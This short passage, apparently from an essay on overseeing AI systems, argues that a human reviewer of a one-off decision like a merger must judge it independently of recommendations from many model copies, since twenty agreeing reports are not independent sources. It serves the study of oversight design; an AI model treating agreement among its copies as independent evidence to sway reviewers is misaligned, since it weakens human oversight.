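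A merger or a new policy happens only once, so sampling can't help. The reviewer has to examine the whole decision, preferably forming a view before reading the copies' recommendations. Otherwise, twenty reports that agree can easily look like twenty independent sources. The reviewer also needs the authority to delay the decision and enough time to find information the copies didn't have.
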